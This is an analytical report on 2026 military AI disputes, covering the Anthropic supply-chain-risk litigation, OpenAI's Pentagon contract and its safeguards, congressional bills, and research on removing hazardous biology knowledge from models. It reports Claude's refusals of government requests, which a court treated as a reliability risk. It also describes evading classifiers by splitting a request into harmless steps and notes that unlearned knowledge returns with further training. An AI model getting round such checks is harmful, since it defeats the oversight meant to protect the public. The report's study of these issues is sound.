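Anthropic's support from both retired military officers and former civilian officials makes it hard to describe the case as civilians against soldiers. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs on the company's side from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, former senior national security officials, and Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defense. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, also supported Anthropic, as did 149 former judges. A senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government.

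At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao focused on AI's unpredictability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Henderson strongly criticised Hegseth's decision.

The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Henderson dissented. The majority concluded that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had stayed within the law and the Constitution.

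*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains the reasoning more fully. Anthropic had argued that the 2018 law required a finding of malice, which Hegseth had not made, but the majority disagreed. Although the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, push updates to it. The majority also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

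The wording of the laws may explain part of the disagreement with Lin. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", so a company with honest motives can more easily fall under section 4713. But the courts also disagreed about matters unrelated to the wording, such as why the government acted.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
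|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes, it is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary | No |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not after delivery, and the Pentagon tests new versions | Training the model and supplying updates give it enough influence |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
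| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Claude's refusals come closest to showing that limiting a model can hinder the military. If a model refuses a lawful request during an operation, the user still needs an answer, whatever the developer's intentions. In that respect, the majority was right to treat motive as secondary.

The refusals are much weaker evidence against Anthropic in particular. The CDC was using a product for the general public, so its experience is a poor guide to Claude Gov. In EdgeRunner AI's test, even the public version of Claude refused far fewer of the veterans' questions than GPT-5.2 did. If refusals make a supplier a security risk, the Pentagon would have to consider giving its other vendors the same label.

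The point about updates also applies to every developer, since each trains its own models and can offer new versions. Under the majority's reading, a secretary could therefore use the designation against almost any AI company whose safeguards he disliked, if he could persuade a court that those safeguards threatened national security. That would give developers a reason to remove safeguards from military models before anyone had checked which safeguards the military needs.

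### Permission and trust, more than capability

The parties argued very little about what Claude can do. Hegseth praised its abilities, and Anthropic told the court that government customers had given only positive feedback on its performance. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Officials also kept discussing government use of Mythos, the company's model for finding software flaws. Capability did come up in the argument about autonomous weapons, where Anthropic said that Claude wasn't good enough and the Pentagon wanted the right to use it anyway.

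The negotiations centred on permission. One change to the contract would have given the Pentagon the right to use the same model for both forbidden purposes, subject to the law. Lin's account includes no mission that either ban had prevented. The bans might still have mattered in a future war, and the Pentagon had good reason to settle the question in advance. But removing Claude from every military system within 180 days would certainly take away abilities that the armed forces were using.

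Trust became the central issue once the case reached the courts. The Pentagon dropped its claim that Anthropic could shut down Claude in battle and argued that nobody could be sure what the company might build into the next version. Better ways to inspect a model for hidden behaviour would help address this concern, but a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would not, because a dishonest supplier could sign it and still poison the model.

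Michael still presents the dispute as one about permission. Freedom Bunker quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Lin described a much narrower dispute, in which Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions and only mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare remained contested. Michael may have meant earlier terms, or he may think the ban on autonomous warfare covers more than Anthropic thinks it does. In the second case, a precise definition might have settled part of the argument.

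### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress requires, and that the court's decision conflicts with Lin's. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Reuters, reports the company's claim that the majority read a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any government contractor.

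The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is difficult to accept when two federal courts have disagreed about whether the government may treat an American company's terms of use as a threat to national security. The government could fairly reply that the courts were interpreting different laws.

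A Trump-aligned think tank had already urged the full court to stay out of the case. The think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). A company that warns the public about its technology can expect opponents to quote those warnings in court, which may discourage other developers from being as frank.

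Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The request was still pending in the second half of November, and the designation remains in force unless Anthropic wins. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that, while it is in force, contractors that rely on Claude for government work face legal risk and disruption to their operations.

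## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and limits set by law

On 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic expired, OpenAI reached an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly backed Anthropic hours earlier, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic had rejected, but said the agreement still ruled out both uses that Anthropic wanted to ban.

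### What the agreement contains

The company explained the deal a day later in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), which includes the main contract clauses. OpenAI lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems that score citizens on their behaviour.

The contract begins by letting the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes". It then narrows this permission, mostly by citing rules that already exist:

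| Red line | Limit in the original contract | Rules cited |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Directive 3000.09, in its version of 25 January 2023 |
| High-stakes automated decisions | The model will not take over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | As above |
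| Mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | The Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives |

The contract also rules out domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws allow it. The Act restricts the use of soldiers as police.

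OpenAI's models will run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as those on drones). OpenAI keeps full discretion over what it calls its safety stack, including the classifiers that check how people use the models, and it will not supply versions without safety training. Engineers with security clearances will work alongside government users, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". In its statement, OpenAI doesn't specify how many there will be or whether they will review individual requests. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

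### How this differs from a usage ban

Anthropic's two bans depended only on the customer's promise to follow them. OpenAI uses existing law to define most of the limits and enforces them through its control of the deployment. It says running its own classifiers lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines.

This arrangement gives OpenAI more power over a model in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the service, and a bad update could block a legitimate request at a critical moment. Under Secretary Michael had feared something similar from Anthropic.

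The Pentagon nevertheless accepted the arrangement, possibly because it objected less to a vendor having technical control than to a vendor claiming the right to decide which lawful operations were acceptable. OpenAI could present its limits as the government's own rules. The company also says that the Pentagon regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans to use the models for it.

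The Pentagon's right to use the model for all lawful purposes could still conflict with OpenAI's discretion over the safety stack. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, the published clauses don't settle which would prevail. They do require use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which might support OpenAI's position, but a commander could reply that a vendor's filter is not one of those protocols.

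### The amendment of 2 March

The agreement provoked an immediate backlash. Users pushed the Claude app past ChatGPT to the top of Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. Altman conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as TechSpot (2026) reported, and said OpenAI should have taken more time over it.

On 2 March OpenAI announced additional contract language. In line with existing law, the first new clause bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. The first version had named only "private information", which, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), left out purchased data such as location and web browsing records.

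The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, named the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency as excluded agencies, according to a second article in Fortune (2026). Any of them would need a separate contract change to use the services.

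The amended surveillance terms look much more like a usage ban than the original terms did. Within a week of its ultimatum to Anthropic, the Pentagon had accepted another vendor's written limit on domestic surveillance, although that limit is still tied to existing law.

### What would stop a search of purchased data

Suppose an officer in an Army base's security office has location records for a million phones, which the Army bought from a data broker. The officer asks the model to find every phone that regularly appears near three bases and to work out where its owner lives. A few owners might be spies, but most are probably Americans who deliver food or drive past on their way to work. Several things could stop the search:

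1. **The officer's employer.** The agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. A base security office is probably not one of them, so the request goes ahead.
2. **Existing law.** An Army lawyer would have to decide whether the surveillance laws allow the search. Anthropic's complaint was that nobody wrote those laws with AI in mind, so the lawyer may well approve it.
3. **The original contract.** It would probably not have stopped the search. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that its wording did not prevent the use of data bought from brokers, and the officer could also argue that a search with a defined purpose is not "unconstrained".
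4. **The amended contract.** The search appears to break it, because the officer would be using commercial data to track identifiable Americans. The officer could reply that the aim is to find foreign spies and that any tracking of Americans is unintentional. This argument is weak if the officer knows that most of the phones belong to Americans.
5. **The model and its classifiers.** Either could block the request. But if the officer uploads only device numbers and coordinates, nothing in the file need reveal that the Army bought the data. The officer could also split the job into harmless-looking steps.
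6. **OpenAI's staff.** They could object if they noticed the search, and the company could ultimately end the contract. By then the officer might already have the addresses.

The amendment matters because the lawyer can now point to a clause that covers purchased data. But if the lawyer accepts the officer's argument about intent, only the technical safeguards and OpenAI's staff remain as checks. Stricter classifiers might also block the same analysis of phones near an American base abroad, where the officer may be looking for people planning an attack.

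### "Safety theater" and other objections

Amodei made the harshest criticism in a 27 February memo to Anthropic's staff, which the news site The Information published. In passages quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of the two sides' messaging "just straight up lies".

Amodei was writing about a competitor on the day the government cut off his company. He wrote before OpenAI had published its clauses, so his accusation can't be a judgement on the amended contract. But the amendment lends some support to his suspicion, because OpenAI was "confident" on 28 February that the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance, yet closed a gap in the wording two days later.

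OpenAI argues that its approach is stronger because other labs had reduced their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That description fits Claude Gov. But a classifier protects people only if it recognises forbidden requests, and OpenAI's statement gives no figures for how often its classifiers do so. Independent tests could show whether "safety theater" is a fair description.

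Other critics focus on the phrase "all lawful purposes", which The Decoder says leaves a lot of leeway. For example, the weapons clause bars the model from directing a weapon only where existing rules require human control, but Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons. Once they have approved one, the Pentagon could argue that no rule requires human control of each attack, so the clause doesn't apply.

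OpenAI answers that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on an edge device, which the agreement doesn't provide. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but less so for a missile battery on a base, which could have a reliable cable to a data centre. In that case, OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers and staff.

A third objection is that the government can change its own rules. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The wording supports this best for Directive 3000.09, because the clause cites a dated version. The surveillance clause cites some Pentagon directives only as "applicable", which could also mean whichever directives apply later.

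President Trump ordered a new directive on autonomous weapons in June, so the question is now a practical one. If OpenAI's reading of the clause is right, its models must still meet the 2023 standard even after the Pentagon replaces it for everyone else. The Pentagon, which dislikes vendors' restrictions, may read the clause differently.

### Terms for the other vendors

The "any lawful use" requirement in Hegseth's January strategy applies to Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon as well as OpenAI. Such terms used to be uncommon. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called "all lawful use" highly unusual language when the Pentagon demanded it of Anthropic.

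The requirement sets only a minimum for what the government may do with a model. It doesn't determine where the model runs or who operates its filters, so two vendors with the same clause could offer very different protection. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab. The other companies might not want them, and Hegseth told Anthropic that none of his many other vendors had ever raised its concerns.

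xAI's model has already contributed to attacks. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer about Grok's role in Maven, the department's main AI-enabled software platform for targeting. The government version of Grok contributed to work that led to strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war.

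This averages one target every three minutes, although many teams may have worked in parallel. If officers approved each strike, none of the weapons was autonomous in the sense OpenAI and Anthropic meant. The most disputed limits therefore don't cover one of the most consequential ways soldiers already use these models.

### What Congress has done

Congress can set limits that apply whichever company supplies the model, usually through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence policy law that it passes every year. The act for fiscal 2026 mostly requires the Pentagon to provide information. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the Pentagon can still waive Directive 3000.09 but must now notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of doing so. The notice must be unclassified and state the reason for the waiver, which weapon it covers and how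 long it will last.

Senators proposed firmer limits in 2026:

- Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban three uses: launching nuclear weapons, certain domestic surveillance, and lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The defence secretary could waive the weapons ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than trained humans.
- Adam Schiff's HALO Act would make a designated commander accountable for each attack or type of attack. According to Gizmodo, it would also protect whistleblowers and restrict the use of AI for mass surveillance.
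- Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons as well as launching them.
- Chris Coons and Jack Reed's RAIDA Act would set testing and certification rules for autonomous weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put parts of these bills into its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, finished on 10 June. The draft drew mainly on the text by Coons and Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft contains the same three bans as Slotkin's bill, without the waiver. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets.

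The draft would also write the directive's review of autonomous weapons into law, so that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it.

In this draft, the senators also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and propose a command for robotic and autonomous systems. A legislator can evidently want both more military AI and stricter limits on it.

The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals, so it might not settle the case of the base security officer. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the weapons, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. According to Just Security, the bans also leave out most of the AI systems likely to affect civilians in war, including those that help humans choose targets.

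The House's version is less prescriptive. It would set up a programme for reporting AI failures and security flaws, and require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 with rules on human responsibility, testing and intervention.

None of this is law yet. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and the House passed its bill on 22 July. The Senate dispute was over issues other than AI. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget.

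In mid-November, staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass a final version by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and work starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so his limits on autonomous weapons would probably return.

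### Vendors or legislators

Trump and Hegseth say that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. They mean mainly the president, but others make the same argument for Congress. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, argues that Congress must set the boundaries for high-stakes uses of AI and that some military decisions are too consequential for machines. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the Pentagon to adopt AI ambitiously, also wants Congress to "set the rules of the road".

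There are good reasons to prefer legislation. Voters can remove legislators who set bad limits. A law also covers every vendor, whereas a general who dislikes one company's contract can switch to another company. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to make it easier to bring in advanced models quickly from several vendors, which gives each vendor less power to insist on its terms. A law also still applies if a company's policy or ownership changes.

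The usual objection to relying on legislation is that it is too slow. The fiscal 2026 NDAA gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major ones. Developers release new models many times a year, so some could be out of date before the Pentagon assesses them. By contrast, OpenAI and the Pentagon revised their surveillance terms in three days.

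Setting a limit quickly is less of an advantage if the Pentagon can negotiate it away just as quickly. Some laws also become outdated faster than others. A required score on a particular test might be obsolete within a year, but a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon doesn't depend on how the model works. Surveillance is harder to legislate for because, as models improve, they can be used to turn more records that once seemed harmless into detailed profiles.

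Slotkin's office accepts that laws must anticipate technology as well as keep up with it. Until Congress passes such laws, a vendor's limits may be the only ones that cover a new use. A vendor could agree to drop its limit once Congress passed a law covering the same use, which would answer part of the complaint about unelected executives. If a company like Anthropic thought the new law was too weak, this arrangement would not satisfy it, and it would have to decide whether to keep selling to the Pentagon.

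## Training models without weapons knowledge

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, which anybody can download and change, contracts and laws offer little protection because the developer can't monitor its use or take it back. Some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of such models altogether. This reduces the capability of the model itself, so the case that safety and defence conflict is strongest here.

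A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts slightly after each batch of text so that the model predicts similar text a little better. No single group of weights holds the facts about viruses, and weights that help the model with a virology exam may also help it answer a question about biological weapons. Removing one subject therefore tends to damage others.

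### Unlearning and the WMDP test

Researchers first tried unlearning, which works on finished models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that much later work uses. Its questions cover knowledge that is related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself, which makes the test safe to publish. It has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. Good unlearning would lower a model's score to that level without lowering its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in 57 subjects.

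The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU. RMU trains a model further so that hazardous text produces scrambled signals inside the network, while ordinary text produces the same signals as before. Later studies found that unlearning mostly hides knowledge instead of erasing it, so further training can restore it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the test's biology questions right, so a model with that score might know a good deal of biology or none.

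### Leaving the material out

O'Brien and colleagues, who include staff of the British government's AI Security Institute, trained new models on text from which they had already removed the hazardous biology. Their filter has two stages:

1. **Keywords.** A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched all the training text for those terms, and about 92% of the documents in the main training stage passed without further checks.
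2. **Classifier.** A small model read the documents that the keywords had caught and separated hazardous biology from ordinary biology. It had learned the difference from about 198,000 labelled examples.

The researchers tested this filter at two strengths. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak version used the classifier in the final stage only, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. Both versions removed more than necessary because the researchers preferred losing harmless documents to missing hazardous ones. They replaced the removed documents with other text so that every model trained on the same amount. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

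The models had 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards, and the unfiltered one scored about 50% on the original biology questions. Because of the problem with long answers, O'Brien and colleagues also prepared two harder versions of the test. One kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answers alone. The filtered models did worse on these than the unfiltered model, though not as badly as models given the best treatment after training. The other version scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The effect of filtering also withstood more than ten times as much further training on the subject as the effects of treatments applied after training.

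The researchers found no noticeable loss in general performance when they tested reading comprehension, everyday reasoning, 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects and, separately, its school and college biology subjects. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the hazardous material. That made sense for their purpose, but a military doctor may need both subjects. An average over 53 subjects can also hide a large loss in one or two.

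Filtering also did not stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. The researchers note that a person who can find such a text could also read it without the model's help.

The other limit is that filtering may not control how a model tends to behave. Earlier experiments that filtered toxic text out of training data sometimes produced models that were easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost any text. If they are right, filtering can't replace the training that stops a model from queuing strikes nobody ordered.

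The researchers also added false biology to the training text, hoping to make the model even harder to misuse, but this brought no convincing improvement. That result is good for military medics, who would be safer with a model that lacked the knowledge than with one that had learned falsehoods.

### Sending one subject to one part of the network

A filter must keep or discard each document as a whole, and it often gets this wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that only 44% of what the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* flagged was hazardous. Otherwise harmless documents can also contain a few hazardous lines. When a developer discards a document, nobody gets a model trained on it, including the people who defend against such weapons.

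*Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed keeping the text in the training data and controlling where in the network the model learns from it. For each batch, training computes a gradient, which is used to adjust each weight. Gradient routing multiplies each part of the gradient by a number that depends on the subject of the text, usually 1 to allow the change or 0 to block it.

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. To separate biology from everything else, it works like this:

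1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for biology. In the main experiment, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which are two of the network's basic components.
2. When the text is clearly about biology, the whole network reads it but only the reserved part changes.
3. When the text is clearly about something else, the developer switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
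4. When the subject is uncertain, the whole network trains as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. A copy saved before this step still has the biology.

In simplified form, the rule for changing the weights is:

$$w_{\text{main}} \leftarrow w_{\text{main}} - \eta\,(1-b)\,g_{\text{main}}, \qquad w_{\text{res}} \leftarrow w_{\text{res}} - \eta\,(1-k)\,g_{\text{res}}$$

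Here $w_{\text{res}}$ are the reserved weights, $w_{\text{main}}$ are the other weights, $g$ is the gradient for each group, and $\eta$ is the step size. For text labelled as biology, $b$ is 1 and the main weights don't change. For text labelled as something else, $k$ is 1 and the reserved weights don't change. For unlabelled text, both $b$ and $k$ are 0 and all the weights change.

Unlabelled biology text can teach some biology to the main weights, but most of the learning from it also ends up in the reserved part once training on labelled text has concentrated biology there. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The main weights learned only as much Spanish from it as they would normally have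 learned from about 1 million tokens. Less leaked into the main weights in larger models, although the largest in this test had just 64 million weights.

### What the neighbouring subjects lose

The main experiment trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with a narrow filter, which removed biology articles, and a broad filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed the damage as a compute penalty:

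$$\text{penalty} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{eq}}}{C}$$

$C$ is the computing power used to train an ordinary model, and $C_{\text{eq}}$ is the amount an ordinary model would need to match the altered one. With a penalty of 38%, the altered model is as good at a subject as an ordinary model trained with 62% of the computing power.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
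|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Both filters improved general knowledge, because the models spent the freed training time on other subjects.

The table shows two ways that filtering out one subject can weaken a model in others. Knowledge of one subject helps with another, so a model that has read no biology articles is slightly worse at medicine even though it has read every medical article. The larger losses come from filtering out too much, as the broad filter does when it discards whole neighbouring subjects.

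For somebody who needs a model that knows medicine but not biology, the narrow filter looks like the best choice. It removes nearly as much biology knowledge as masking does, with less than a fifth of the damage to neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues argue, however, that larger models learn more from each document and might pick up a dangerous ability from the few that a filter misses. That is plausible, but their models were too small to take a test like WMDP, so the researchers could measure only how well the models predicted text.

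They repeated the experiment with Wikipedia's "Military and Warfare" category as the subject to remove. The neighbouring subjects were history, biography and transportation, and the pattern was much the same as for biology. A developer could in principle train a civilian model that knows little about war, though it would probably be noticeably worse at history.

The configuration that removes biology best also weakens the copy that keeps it. That copy has an 85% penalty on biology, so a defence user with special access would receive a model about as good at the subject as an ordinary one after 15% of its training. Looser masking reduced this penalty to 30%, and the copy with the reserved part deleted still had an 88% penalty. Shilov and colleagues present these as early findings, and better settings may exist.

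### A module for each subject

Two papers from 2026 address the weakness of the fuller copy and test larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. Each module learns only from text on its subject, except that the developer occasionally switches it on during ordinary text so that the rest of the network works with or without it. Text on a sensitive subject also changes the main network, but only some of the time, so that the model learns the subject without storing too much of it there.

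After training, the developer can switch on any combination of modules. The researchers used four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private software. These four modules allow 16 combinations. This suits the security principle of least privilege, under which people get only the access that their work requires. A virology laboratory could have the virology module without the other three.

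The 800-million-weight model performed nearly as well on general text as an ordinary one. On the sensitive subjects, it matched five separately filtered models, which together took five times as much computing power to train. When half the training text had no labels, the modules removed much more knowledge of these subjects than filtering did, with a compute penalty of 40% on the removed subjects, compared with 15% for filtering.

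Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, those without knowledge of a subject fell further behind an ordinary model in that subject while staying close to it elsewhere. The researchers suggest that a small model improves in any field mostly by learning ordinary language, which it can learn from other text, whereas a large model also learns the specialised facts. This is encouraging for developers, but the experiments included only one run for each of the two largest sizes. The researchers also don't know how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They add that it may be impossible to separate two abilities cleanly when they overlap heavily.

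### Removing knowledge from larger, existing models

Masking and modules both require training a model from scratch, which few organisations can afford for a large model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with models that are already trained. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. A component called the router chooses a few experts to process each token.

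REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Further training steers hazardous text towards the new experts and ordinary text away from them. The developer then deletes the new experts and runs a light round of unlearning on the remaining model, because deletion alone leaves much of the hazardous knowledge in place. The developer can put the experts back to give authorised users a full version.

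Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tried this on three published models, including two with 26 billion and 35 billion weights. The table gives accuracy after all versions of each model had the same ordinary further training.

| Model | Version | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Ordinary | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| | Full | 81.7% | 80.7% |
| | Public | 42.8% | 78.7% |
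| Intern-S2 | Ordinary | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| | Full | 78.6% | 84.1% |
| | Public | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 4 | Ordinary | 78.8% | 74.9% |
| | Full | 76.4% | 73.9% |
| | Public | 41.3% | 70.5% |

With REX, the full versions score 2 to 6 points below the ordinary models on hazardous biology, so an authorised defence user would get most of the knowledge. The public versions are less satisfactory because they score well above the 25% expected from guessing, and Intern-S2 answers more than half the questions correctly. But every unlearning method in the comparison left more hazardous biology knowledge in the model after the same further training.

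According to the paper's summary, deletion changes Qwen3.5's general knowledge score by less than 3 points. That figure compares the public version with the full version, which had already lost some general knowledge. Before the further training, the drop from the original model was 5.2 points.

Even 5.2 points sounds modest, but the loss was concentrated. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions, and across the three models they accounted for 57% to 75% of the decrease. The average drop within those subjects follows from a simple formula:

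$$d = \frac{s\,D}{q}$$

Scores fell by 5.2 points on the whole exam, and the neighbouring subjects make up 15% of its questions. Scores on those subjects fell by about 20 points if they account for 57% of the overall drop, and by about 26 points if they account for 75%. Scores on the other subjects fell by only 1 to 3 points.

Removing hacking knowledge damaged general knowledge less. After further training, Qwen3.5's public version scored at chance on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and only about 1 point below the ordinary model on MMLU. Removing hacking knowledge also lowered Gemma 4's score on school mathematics from 71% to 54%, but further training reversed almost all of the drop. Anyone who removes a subject therefore needs to test subjects that seem unrelated to it.

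### A medic and a chemical-protection unit

Suppose a medic at a field hospital has only the public version of a model and asks it 100 questions during a disease outbreak. Ten fall within the removed subject because they concern a pathogen that could also be used as a weapon. Forty are on neighbouring subjects, such as infections, drug doses and genetics. The other fifty are on other matters, such as water supplies and paperwork.

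Jin and colleagues report Intern-S2's scores on neighbouring subjects separately, from before the further training. The public version answered 68.2% of questions correctly in those subjects and 83.2% in others. A comparison version, which had the light unlearning but kept all its original experts, scored 85.8% in the neighbouring subjects and 84.2% in others. On hazardous biology, the original model scored 83.4% and the public version 29.6%.

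If the medic's questions were as hard as the test questions, an intact model would answer about 85 of the 100 correctly and the public version about 72. Of the 13 extra mistakes, about 5 would be in the removed subject, 7 in the neighbouring subjects and fewer than 1 in the rest, so more than half would be in subjects that nobody wanted to remove. The light unlearning alone left the neighbouring subjects almost intact, but the hazardous knowledge came back much more easily.

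There is less evidence about chemical-protection units, whose soldiers need to know how to recognise exposure, choose protective suits, place detectors and clean equipment. None of these studies removed knowledge of chemical weapons, so their results don't show how much removing it would harm such a unit. The subjects closest to chemical weapons would probably include toxicology and industrial safety, which also matter to hospitals and factories.

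The methods offer these two users quite different things:

| Method | What a defence user could get | Main drawback for that user |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | The original model, if the developer kept it | The developer must maintain a second model |
| Filtering | A restricted library, or a second model trained on all the text | A library may lack the answer, and a second training run costs about as much as the first |
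| Selective gradient masking | The copy saved before deletion | That copy knows the subject less well than an ordinary model |
| Modules | The main model plus the modules for the user's job | No tests above 5 billion weights |
| REX | The version with the added experts | Slightly weaker than an ordinary model |

The library comes from a suggestion by O'Brien and colleagues. Filtered models can use information in the prompt, so a provider could connect one to a database of sensitive documents for trusted users only. The medic's system could then look up the treatment manual and give the relevant pages to the model. The army could also correct the manual overnight, whereas correcting a model means training it again.

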